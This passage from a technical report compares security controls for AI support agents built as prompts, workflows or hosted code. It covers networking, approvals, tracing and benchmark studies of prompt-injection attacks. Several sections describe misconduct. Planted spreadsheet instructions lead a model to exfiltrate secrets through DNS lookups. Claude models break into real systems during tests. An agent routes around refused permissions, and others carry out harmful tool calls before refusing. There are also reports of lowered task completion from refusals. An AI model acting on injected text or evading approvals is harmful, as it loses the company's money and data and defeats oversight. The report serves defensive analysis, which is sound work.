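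In early June, Microsoft's overview still stated that private networking worked for prompt and workflow agents but not for hosted ones. That same week, the setup guide explained how to use it with hosted agents, subject to two limits. The customer had to include network injection when first creating the Foundry account, and the registry with the agent's image had to stay reachable over its public address. The overview was probably out of date, since the guide was more specific and matched the April launch.

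The general release on July 9 included virtual network integration. In September, Brady advised customers to plan the network alongside the deployment but did not mention either limit.

The limit on account creation probably still applies in December 2026, because Microsoft states the same rule for its managed network and none of the later announcements withdraws it. A team that has already built its support desk in an ordinary account will probably have to create a new account, redeploy, and grant the agent's permissions again.

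The registry limit is less certain. In the June test, m5i-work turned off public access to the registry and could still deploy a hosted agent and get an answer from it. The test used a premium registry with its own private endpoint, and the project's account had permission to read the image. But the test was part of a draft change, which doesn't commit Microsoft to supporting the arrangement. A company that needs a private registry should try this setup in a test account first. Customers who deploy from source code, which Microsoft has offered since June, don't need their own registry.

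A registry with a public address still requires a sign-in, so the address alone doesn't expose anyone's code. However, someone with a stolen registry password can sign in from anywhere.

| | Prompt-configured | Workflow | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private outbound traffic | Announced March 16 | Listed as supported in June | In preview from April, generally available July 9 |
| Path of outgoing traffic | Data proxy | Data proxy for the prompt agents inside it | Own network interface, with tool calls through the data proxy |
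| Position in December 2026 | Supported | Product retired; depends on where the customer runs the file | Supported, but plan it before creating the account |

### Name lookups from Amazon's sandbox

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code that a developer or model wrote. Amazon gives each interpreter its own small virtual machine and offers three network modes. Public mode allows any connection, and VPC mode uses the customer's private network. Amazon advertised the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still look up domain names.

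A DNS lookup can carry data. To find the address of a name, a computer sends a query that eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The name in the query can contain a short piece of data, which the owner can read, and the reply can carry a short message back. By making many lookups, a program can slowly exchange data with the domain's owner without opening an ordinary connection.

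BeyondTrust's demonstration met all three conditions for theft. The researchers planted instructions in a spreadsheet file, which served as the untrusted text. The model wrote code that followed these instructions. The code read invented customer records and keys from a storage area that the interpreter's account could access, then sent them out through lookups. The account's permissions determined how much the code could take. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account, and Unit 42 also criticised the role's breadth.

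BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Amazon deployed a fix on November 1 but had withdrawn it by November 17, and in December it decided to correct the description of sandbox mode instead. Amazon said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach its S3 storage service. It recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classifies the case as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

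On April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, Amazon closed the route in sandbox mode after all. Gębala tested VPC mode, which Amazon had recommended, on April 26 and reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that name lookups still got out unless the customer had added Amazon's separate firewall for them. A customer who had moved to VPC mode for better isolation but hadn't added the firewall would by then have been worse off than one who had stayed in sandbox mode.

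### Testing isolation from inside

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but an unnoticed misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet.

A company can look for such mistakes by running a harmless test program where the agent runs. The program tries to contact a company-owned server and to look up a name in a company-owned domain. The team then has to check the logs at the receiving end, because an error message inside the sandbox isn't enough to show that nothing got out. In BeyondTrust's first test, the connection seemed to fail, but the researchers' server had recorded the lookup.

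The test is also worth running on Foundry, where a test program can show in a few minutes whether a particular company's agents can reach the open internet. Microsoft promises "no public egress", but Aviatrix, a network security company that sells products for blocking outbound traffic, warns that tool calls can pass unblocked through the agents' subnet to the open internet. The two descriptions probably assume different set-ups, since network injection only delivers the traffic to the customer's network, and where it goes next depends on the customer's routes and firewall.

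### Allow-lists and inspecting proxies

An allow-list names the destinations an agent may contact, and the firewall blocks everything else. This works better than a list of forbidden sites, because an attacker can register a new domain at any time. Aviatrix gives the example of a hijacked hosted agent that collects confidential documents and tries to upload them to the attacker's domain. The upload fails if the domain isn't on the list, no matter how the attacker worded the prompt injection.

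An attacker can get around the list of approved destinations by using one that is already on it. A sample rule in Microsoft's guide to managed networks allows traffic to "Storage", meaning all of Azure's storage service. The support desk needs only one storage account, but this rule also covers any account an attacker has opened. Another sample rule allows every address ending in `openai.azure.com`, where many customers have their own resources. Approved domains can also change hands, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak did. Even a rule for a single well-run website is risky if strangers can have accounts there, because the agent could post the data to the attacker's account.

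The safest outbound rule allows traffic to only one resource. In Foundry's managed network, a private endpoint rule can name the company's own storage account, which makes the broad rule for the storage service unnecessary. The rules apply to a whole Foundry account, so a destination opened for one agent is open to all the others. An agent that reads tickets from strangers should have its own account if the other agents need many destinations.

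Most connections are encrypted, so a firewall can usually identify the domain the agent contacts but can't read what it sends. An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. It can distinguish the company's storage account from the attacker's by the credentials or the full address, and it can block a message that contains card numbers. But an attacker can have the agent scramble the numbers first, and a size limit wouldn't help much, because a thousand card numbers are only about 16 kilobytes.

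A proxy that inspects encrypted traffic presents its own certificate in place of the real server's, and programs that don't trust that certificate refuse to connect. Microsoft tells Foundry customers to make sure their firewall doesn't do this to the agents' traffic. Aviatrix reports that inspecting all of a hosted agent's traffic stops the agent from obtaining sign-in tokens and fetching its image. A company that wants inspection has to exempt the addresses the platform needs and inspect the rest, then test the agent again.

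A company also needs its own network to inspect traffic, because it can't bring its own firewall to the managed one. The managed network can block a hijacked agent's upload, but it doesn't yet log outgoing traffic, so the security team won't find the attempt in a network log.

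## Who can change an agent, approve its actions and see what it did

If the head of support decides to raise the refund limit from 100 to 200 dollars, the number of people who see the change before it affects customers depends largely on where the company has written the limit.

### Raising the refund limit

In the prompt-configured support desk, the limit is written as a sentence in the agent's prompt. The head of support can raise it from 100 to 200 by editing that sentence in the portal and saving. According to Microsoft, every edit creates a new version of the agent, and by default all traffic goes to the newest version, including traffic from Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The new limit therefore takes effect at once, even if the head of support mistypes it as 2,000.

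The company can prevent this by pinning the agent to one version, so that edits don't reach users until somebody changes the pinned version. Microsoft's *Create an agent version* also describes a preview setting that marks a version as a draft so that it doesn't go live automatically. Neither setting is the default, and neither requires a second person's approval.

Foundry's roles don't separate these duties either. Microsoft lists one permission that covers both creating a version and choosing which version is live, and the basic Foundry User role includes it. Employees who call the agent directly with their own Entra accounts need the same role. A company that gives its whole support team this role so they can use the agent also lets them all rewrite it. Microsoft recommends custom roles that separate the two rights. Under the older publishing model, a Foundry User could create a version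 but needed a higher role to put it live, so the newer model has removed a built-in check.

In the workflow desk, the limit can be a condition in the file that sends any refund above 100 dollars to a person. Foundry's workflow builder kept the canvas and the YAML synchronised (Microsoft, 2025), so someone could change this condition without going through a code repository. Now that the builder has been retired, the file belongs to the customer's own program and will usually be in a repository. The change appears there as one altered line, and the team can require a colleague to approve it before it takes effect.

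In the hosted desk, the limit is a number in the Python code. A careful team has a colleague review any change to it, runs tests, builds an image and deploys it as a new version. Foundry doesn't check that the change was reviewed or tested, so anyone with permission to write to the registry and create agent versions can build an image on a laptop and deploy it without review. Nobody can review the image itself by reading it, because it contains thousands of library and operating system files. The company should therefore give those two permissions only to its build system, and can also sign its images.

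| Where the limit is | Review it usually gets | How someone could avoid the review | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the portal | None, unless the company adds one | No need to | On saving, unless the company has pinned a version |
| Workflow file in a repository | A colleague reads the changed line | Edit the copy on the server | When the program next loads the file |
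| Code in an image | Code review and tests | Push an image from another machine | When new sessions start on the new version |

At all three desks, the payment system will still reject refunds above 100 dollars until somebody also raises the cap in that system. This is a nuisance for the head of support, but it also prevents an insider who can edit only the agent from raising the limit alone.

### Reviewing a workflow like configuration

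Microsoft tells developers to write workflows in YAML and "review them like configuration". This is good advice for reviewing the order of the steps. For example, a reviewer can see from one changed line that refunds of 150 dollars will no longer need a person's approval.

The support router refers to `BillingAgent` by name, without a version number. Unless somebody has pinned that agent, an edit to its prompt in the portal can change how the workflow handles bills. The YAML file stays the same, so the repository shows no change to review.

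A reviewer who reads the prompt as well can still misjudge its effect. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) shows this with an example on Anthropic's service for running agents from stored settings. The example agent assigns support tickets to one of four teams, and its first version got 19 of 20 test tickets right. Nowicki then added a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage, rate limits, quotas or request volume should go to the platform team. With the new rule, the agent sent two of the five billing tickets to the right team, down from four. The company in the example charges by usage, so customers who dispute a bill also write about API usage.

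The new rule was in plain English, and many reviewers would have approved it. Five billing tickets are a small sample, but when Nowicki reran the first version, it again got four right, so the rule is a more likely cause than chance. A reviewer therefore needs test results as well as the text of the change.

Anthropic's service has no built-in approval for prompt updates, and anyone with a key in the workspace can make one. Nowicki recommends that production programs always request a specific version, and that the company keep the version number in a configuration file that people review. Anyone can then create and test new versions, but a new one reaches customers only after somebody approves its number. Foundry customers can use a similar procedure, but Foundry stores the chosen version number with the agent, so anyone with the Foundry User role can change it.

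The test tickets for the new refund limit should ask for 150, 200 and 250 dollars, and some should claim that the finance department has approved an exception. The results only give an estimate of how often the model in the prompt-configured desk will stay within the limit.

### What people notice when they approve actions

A company can also have a person approve or reject actions while the agent is running. In the simplest arrangement, the harness pauses before a tool call and shows the employee the tool's name and parameters. A request to refund 180 dollars on a particular charge is easy to understand, but a shell command often isn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the approval prompt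 showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

People also pay less attention to approval requests when they get many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this isn't necessarily careless. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

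An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects, though this wouldn't explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

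Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans over quality rather than safety, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they do read plans.

Letting users write rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but it may not make them more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked about each action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. People who had written their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules still referred to them. The two groups didn't see the same mix of actions, so the difference doesn't prove that writing rules made people less careful. But the rules also gave less protection overall, blocking 25 percentage points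 less overreach among the first participants than asking each time did.

A support manager who approves refunds one at a time may not notice that one customer has asked for twenty this month. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. For refunds, the screen should take the amount, the customer's name and the earlier refunds from the payment system, not from the agent's summary, which a sentence planted in the ticket may have influenced.

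### Where to put the approval

A workflow file can contain an approval step, and the engine pauses whenever a run reaches it. An employee chatting with the agent can't turn the step off, but someone who can edit the file can delete it. Runs that take another branch skip the step.

The position of the approval step matters because the engine treats the whole billing agent as one step. If the agent has the refund tool and approval comes afterwards, the refund has already been paid when the manager sees the request. If approval comes first, the manager has to agree before the agent has worked out the amount. The billing agent should therefore only propose a refund. The workflow can then ask the manager for approval and, once it is given, call a function that pays exactly the approved amount. Agent Framework can save a waiting workflow and resume it later, so the manager might not answer until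 the next morning. The payment system should then check again that nobody has refunded the charge in the meantime.

In a hosted agent, the developer's code can decide which refunds need approval. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against leaving this decision to the model, because a planted instruction could cause it to skip the review. Microsoft recommends defining the triggers in code and having the orchestrating program enforce them, if necessary in the middle of a tool call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that the program first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person.

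At the support desk, the program could refuse any refund request that doesn't match a real charge, refund confirmed duplicate charges up to 200 dollars and send the rest to a manager. If this leaves a dozen requests a week instead of several hundred, the manager has time to read them. A workflow can apply the same rules through conditions that check data from the payment system, while a prompt-configured agent needs the rules in its refund tool.

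Anthropic's classifier is a model, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's advice, because the classifier is separate from the agent and the agent doesn't control whether the check runs. The classifier is also meant for shell commands, which are too varied to list in advance. However, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

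A refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. When a manager refuses a refund, the program should record the refusal against that charge in the payment system, so the agent can't pay out the money through a different tool.

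### What a trace records

A trace is a record of one run, divided into steps such as model calls and tool calls, with their times and any errors. It can also include each step's input and output text. On Foundry, tracing is off until someone with the Foundry Account Owner or Foundry Owner role connects the project to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. Microsoft says the platform collects no trace data before then, so a company that connects its project after an attack may find no record of the attack.

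Microsoft says that once the connection exists, Foundry traces prompt agents, workflows and hosted agents without code changes. As of April 2026, tracing was generally available only for prompt agents and in preview for workflows and hosted agents. The portal shows traces from the last 90 days.

| Form | Recorded once tracing is on | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-configured | Model and tool calls | Nothing for the agent itself |
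| Workflow file in the customer's own program | Calls to agents that run in Foundry | A connection from the program to the monitoring service, to record the workflow's own steps |
| Hosted | Requests, plus model and tool calls if the agent uses a supported framework | Records of the developer's own logic, such as a refused refund |

The company also has to decide whether to store the text of conversations. Microsoft advises turning this off in production unless the company needs it. Without the text, investigators can see that the agent issued a refund at 14:05, but not the sentence in the ticket that led to it. However, storing the text puts another copy of customers' details in the monitoring service, where everyone with permission to read traces can see them. As a compromise, the company can record the ticket number and leave the text in the ticket system, where investigators can look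 it up.

The right to edit an agent doesn't include the right to read its traces. A Foundry User sees only summary figures and needs a separate role, such as Monitoring Reader, to open a trace. This protects customers' privacy, but the company has to assign the role to its security team before an attack happens.

A full trace contains the text the model received and the tool call that followed, but not why the model made the call. A malicious library in a hosted agent can also open a network connection without creating a trace entry, and an attacker who controls the container may be able to falsify the entries the program itself produces. The payment system's log is therefore better evidence of what the company paid.

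Traces also don't record who changed the agent. According to Microsoft's description, the record of a version contains its creation time but no field for its creator. A company that edits prompts in the portal therefore needs another way to find out who raised the refund limit. For example, it could keep the prompt in a repository, which normally records an author for every change, and let only the build system publish it.

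### Going back to an old version and stopping an agent

Foundry itself checks roles and prevents anyone from altering a saved version. The customer has to arrange the other controls, including pinned versions, a second reviewer, approval steps and tracing.

Because old versions can't change, the company can undo a bad prompt edit by directing traffic back to the previous version. Hosted agents work the same way, although open sessions stay on the version they started with. The older version's image may also contain libraries with known flaws.

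A rollback restores only the agent's definition. The agent keeps the same identity across versions, so if the company gave it access to the bank details for version 8, it still has that access after a rollback to version 7. A rollback also doesn't change documents in a knowledge source, notes in the agent's memory or refunds already paid.

Stopping an agent is harder than rolling it back. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed an agent's enabled or disabled status as something customers couldn't change. Microsoft's *Disable an agent* now describes a command that blocks new sessions but lets active ones finish. This is suitable for retiring an agent, but during an attack it may leave the hijacked session running.

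Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents* states that hosted agents have no manual stop. Deleting the whole agent ends its active sessions but also permanently deletes every version. According to Microsoft's *Delete an agent version*, the customer can instead delete a single hosted version. Foundry normally blocks this while the version has active sessions, but the customer can force the deletion, which also deletes those sessions. Before deleting an agent or version, the team should save any files it needs as evidence, if there is time.

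A company that runs a workflow file in its own program can stop the workflow by stopping the program. The agents named in the file remain available in Foundry, though, so anyone with access can still call the billing agent directly. The company should also discard saved runs, because the program could resume one after a restart.

Disabling the agent's Entra identity, whichever form it takes, stops the agent from getting new tokens. But tokens it already holds work until they expire, and tools that use a stored key or an employee's sign-in aren't affected. The quickest way to protect the money is to block the agent's refunds in the payment system, which works even if the agent is still running. Someone on duty at night and at weekends needs permission to do this, and the company should test the procedure in advance.

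## Experiments that compare agent designs

No one seems to have published an experiment that builds the same agent in all three forms and attacks each version. Such an experiment would need to keep the model, tools, permissions and tickets the same, so that only the form could explain a difference in the results. Researchers have instead varied single parts of the design: the harness, the framework that connects a team of agents, the number of agents, or the way an agent reaches its tools. Most report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

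### The same models in different harnesses

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It tested three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 5) in each of three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex). Each of the nine combinations faced the same 450 cases, for a total of 4,050 runs. In every case, a user made an ordinary request while a file, web page, tool server or other source contained planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if records of the run or the state of the machine showed that the harm had occurred.

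The attacks succeeded in 37% of all runs. The average rate across the harnesses was 58.8% for DeepSeek, 49.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% for Opus 5. The averages for the three harnesses differed by only 5.4 percentage points, so Kuang and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness.

This conclusion depends heavily on Opus 5, since the other two models are less than 10 points apart. The harness averages also combine effects that partly cancel out. DeepSeek's rate was 17 points lower in Claude Code (51.6%) than in Codex (68.4%), but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in Claude Code (52.4%) was above its own average. For these two models, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model, though the safest harness differs between them.

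Opus 5's low attack success rate came with refusals. While under attack, it completed 73% of users' tasks in Claude Code but only 30% in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex. It was also more vulnerable to one type of attack than its low average suggests. In 17 of the 60 successful attacks against it, instructions from the network led the agent to delete or corrupt important data. All ten attacks of this type in Claude Code succeeded.

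To run the tests unattended, Kuang and colleagues turned off the harnesses' approval prompts and Codex's internal sandbox. These are two of the main protections a harness can offer, so the experiment probably understates how much harnesses differ in normal use. The researchers also kept a test case only if its attack worked in at least two of three attempts on one fixed combination of model and harness, which favours attacks that suit that combination.

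Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, reach the opposite conclusion, calling harness design the dominant factor for most of the agents they tested. They ran 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct attacks on eight combinations of model and harness in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. But only GPT-5.2 ran in two harnesses, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

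| Model and harness | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Agents SDK | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Moving GPT-5.2 from the Agents SDK to OpenClaw lowered the two attack rates by 11 and 20 points. Within OpenClaw, however, the rates differed between models by 24 and 31 points. These results suggest that the harness has a substantial effect, but not that it matters more than the model. The harness effect may also be overstated, because Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against an earlier GPT model in the Agents SDK and kept those that worked, so OpenClaw faced attacks designed for a different harness. The other two harnesses, Claude Code and Google's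 Agent Development Kit, each ran with a single model that no other harness used, so their results can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

Chen and colleagues found that agents in the Agents SDK and Google's kit often carried out a harmful tool call and then refused the request. They suspect this happens because these harnesses run several tool calls as a batch, while Claude Code and OpenClaw run them one at a time. At the support desk, such an agent could issue a refund before refusing to give it. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the batching, though a team that writes its own harness could easily do so.

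Smaller comparisons also suggest that no harness is safest against every attack. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses, and the overall attack success rate ranged from 40.0% to 48.6%. Malicious emails succeeded 45.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot, but malicious skills succeeded slightly more often in OpenClaw. A company whose agent reads email would learn more from the email figures than from the overall rates.

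*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model on the same code repository in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It identifies two harness features that can reverse a result and that could be combined in one harness. Claude Code resisted one attack better because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to object. Copilot CLI resisted a variant of the attack better because its built-in prompt stresses security.

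### A model alone and inside a coding agent

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which the user asks for malicious software. The researchers sent the same requests to seven models, both directly and through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. On average, running a model inside the agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6.

This figure is the mean of seven separate ratios and covers only requests that openly named the attack and started from an empty folder. The average success rate itself rose from 31% to 45%, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 34% to 15%. The agent often agreed to help but then asked a question, which nobody in the automated test answered.

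Most of the other models did worse, and the logs contain a likely explanation. When a model refused, OpenHands sent a scripted message telling it to continue. The model then started planning, often reinterpreted the request as an educational example, and developed it into a working program. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of tools and planning from the effect of pressing the model after a refusal. A developer can remove that pressure by making the harness end the task when the model refuses.

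Saha and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in a second coding agent, SWE-Agent. The overall attack rates were almost identical, at 31% and 32%, but the two agents differed in which requests succeeded. When the request named the attack, SWE-Agent produced harmful code 29% of the time and OpenHands 15%. When the request described the same attack in neutral words, the rates were 33% for SWE-Agent and 49% for OpenHands. The test also included Codex, but with a different model, so that result can't separate the agent's effect from the model's.

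### Two frameworks for teams of agents

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same seven-agent student information system in AutoGen and in CrewAI. They ran each of 13 attacks once on each version with each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 31 of 65 runs on AutoGen and 45 of 65 on CrewAI. The models barely differed overall, with 14 to 16 of 26 attacks succeeding against each.

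Each combination was run only once, but the results are hard to explain by chance. Every attack that worked on AutoGen also worked on CrewAI with the same model, and 14 more worked only on CrewAI. Ten of those 14 were on Grok 2 or Nova Pro, so the framework made much less difference with Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o.

The cause is less clear, because the two versions also arranged the agents differently. In AutoGen, an agent handed the whole conversation to the next one, and specialists could pass work to each other. In CrewAI, an orchestrator assigned every task and collected the results. Nguyen and Husain suspect that explicit handovers gave the models more opportunities to refuse, and that the full history helped specialists recognise an attack. Testing this would require running both arrangements in the same framework. Nearly all the attacks came from the user, so the experiment provides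 little evidence about planted text that spreads through a shared conversation.

Many of the successes were also minor. Seven of the 13 attacks only tried to make the system reveal its agents' names, instructions or tools. An eighth was a request for legitimate student data, which the researchers counted as an attack although it was meant as a baseline. Without that request, the totals are 29 and 42 of 60, so the gap between the frameworks stays about the same.

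### Teams that do harm without an attacker

Even without an attack, a team of agents can produce a less safe result than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

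With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

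Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, and their agents were less likely to act when they noticed that patients would die. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and in the news task it was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

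Experiments that changed the team give stronger evidence. The most reliable remedy in both tasks was to have the manager both name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and write down the safety requirements for everyone. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

The support desk's triage and billing agents could likewise each do their own job correctly and still miss a pattern of repeated refunds. One agent, or one step in the program, has to be responsible for checking the overall result and able to stop it.

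All five models were Claude models in one harness. The team was larger than the single agent, and its members also had narrower instructions and separate conversations. Srinivasan and colleagues defined the team in a YAML file that set roles, tools and connections, but the agents decided for themselves when to act. The results therefore apply more to teams in general than to workflows with a fixed order.

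Teams of agents do not always behave worse. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. On average, a multi-agent arrangement lowered the safety scores by less than one point compared with calling the model directly. But these tests consist of questions rather than a large task to divide, so each agent had little chance to leave a problem to another.

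### Tools in the program or on a separate server

A developer can make the refund tool a function in the agent's own program or put it on a separate server that the agent reaches through MCP. Two experiments compared these designs and got opposite results. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios with seven models. The attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calls and 62.6% with MCP. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ran 847 scenarios with three models, and the attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP.

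The two teams assumed different attackers. Many of the attacks by Gasmi and colleagues altered a tool's definition or the contents of a call. With function calls, the attacker could do this by intercepting traffic to the model's interface, but MCP also required breaking into the tool server. Maloyan and Namiot assumed the attacker already controlled a tool server and could use it to plant text that made the model misuse tools on other servers. This attack succeeded in 61.3% of MCP cases, compared with 19.7% for the equivalent with direct calls.

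The overall rates in the second experiment also cover different sets of attacks. MCP lets a server ask the agent's model to process a text, and a hostile server can use this to send the model instructions that look like the user's. This attack succeeded 67.2% of the time and has no counterpart with direct calls. But MCP was also more vulnerable to attacks that exist in both designs. For example, manipulating a tool's response succeeded 52.1% of the time with MCP and 28.4% with direct calls.

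For the support desk, who owns the server matters more than the protocol. If the company runs its own refund server, the payment credentials stay out of the agent's program, whereas adding a third party's server gives a new attacker a way in. The company faces this choice with all three forms of agent, so neither experiment favours one of them.

### Why success rates from different benchmarks don't form a ranking

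Ranking all these percentages in one list would not show which agent is safest. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Researchers make similar mistakes when they compare rates for agents tested with different attacks, attacker powers or definitions of success.

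An agent's measured attack success rate can depend on how many attempts the benchmark allows. Suppose an attack on the support desk has a 5% chance of success each time. If a benchmark gives the attacker 20 independent attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A benchmark that allows one attempt would give about 5% for the same agent.

The choice of attacks matters just as much. Kuang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both discarded attacks that failed during development, so their success rates measure how well proven attacks carry over to other agents, not how many malicious tickets would succeed at a real company. Both groups tested OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but in different releases. Indirect attacks succeeded 42% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test and about 56% of the time in Kuang and colleagues'.

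Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Kuang and colleagues required evidence of actual harm, whereas Nguyen and Husain counted attempts that an outside safeguard had blocked. Such measurement choices can have large effects. In Gringras's study, switching the same questions from multiple choice to free answers, along with the scoring method, shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the agent design around the model explained 0.5%.

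Comparing designs within one benchmark avoids most of these problems, provided the benchmark's attacks weren't tuned to one of the designs. Real attackers adapt their texts to the agent they target, so a fair test would tune the attacks separately for each design.

### Which forms the experiments represent

| Form | Closest experiments | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-configured | Ready-made harnesses tested by Kuang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues | A provider's own closed harness with a few narrow tools |
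| Workflow | Teams tested by Nguyen and Husain and Srinivasan and colleagues | A file that fixes the order, branches and approvals |
| Hosted | All of the above, plus the coding agents tested by Saha and colleagues | The developer's own checks, the agent's account and flaws in its libraries |

The experiments provide the most evidence about hosted agents, because a developer can package any of these harnesses or frameworks in a container. But they mostly measure whether a model gives in to an attack, and don't test checks written in code, such as the refund limit. *Contain, Conform, Compare* tested a container's isolation, but not whether outsiders could mislead the model inside it.

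Workflow files have hardly been tested. In the closest experiment, Triedman and colleagues tried a fixed order in AutoGen, without branches. The comparisons also omit simple prompt-configured agents on a provider's platform, even though these are the easiest to create. The harnesses tested usually had a shell and broad file access, which makes them more like Microsoft's Copilot harness than a support agent with three tools.

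A company could run the missing experiment by building its support agent in declarative, workflow and hosted versions and sending each the same malicious tickets. The number of tickets needed depends on how often attacks succeed. It would take about 80 tickets per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,100 for a difference between 2% and 4%. As models get better at resisting injections, small tests will increasingly miss real differences between designs.

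## Whether one form is safer than the others

No experiment has compared the three forms directly, so any claim that one is the safest has to rest on reasoning about how attacks work. There is a plausible and at least partly correct argument for each form.

### The prompt-configured agent and the least code

The case for the prompt-configured agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker can get in only through the attack surface.
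2. The attack surface consists of what the customer writes.
3. The customer writes the least for a prompt-configured agent.
4. Therefore, the prompt-configured agent has the smallest attack surface and is the safest.

By definition, attackers can get in only through the attack surface, and customers usually do write the least for this form. The Copilot harness, which Hollan presents as a way to build prompt agents, makes this somewhat less clear because it adds a shell and a sandbox. The conclusion also depends on a small attack surface being safe, but a single entry point can be enough for an attack. Tenable's travel agent gave away a holiday because one of its actions could write to the price field.

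An agent's attack surface includes more than what the customer writes. ForcedLeak relied on an outsider's text in a web form and on an expired domain that Salesforce still approved, neither of which came from the customers. Tickets, the provider's harness and the systems behind the tools are also part of the surface, and customers don't reduce these parts by writing less.

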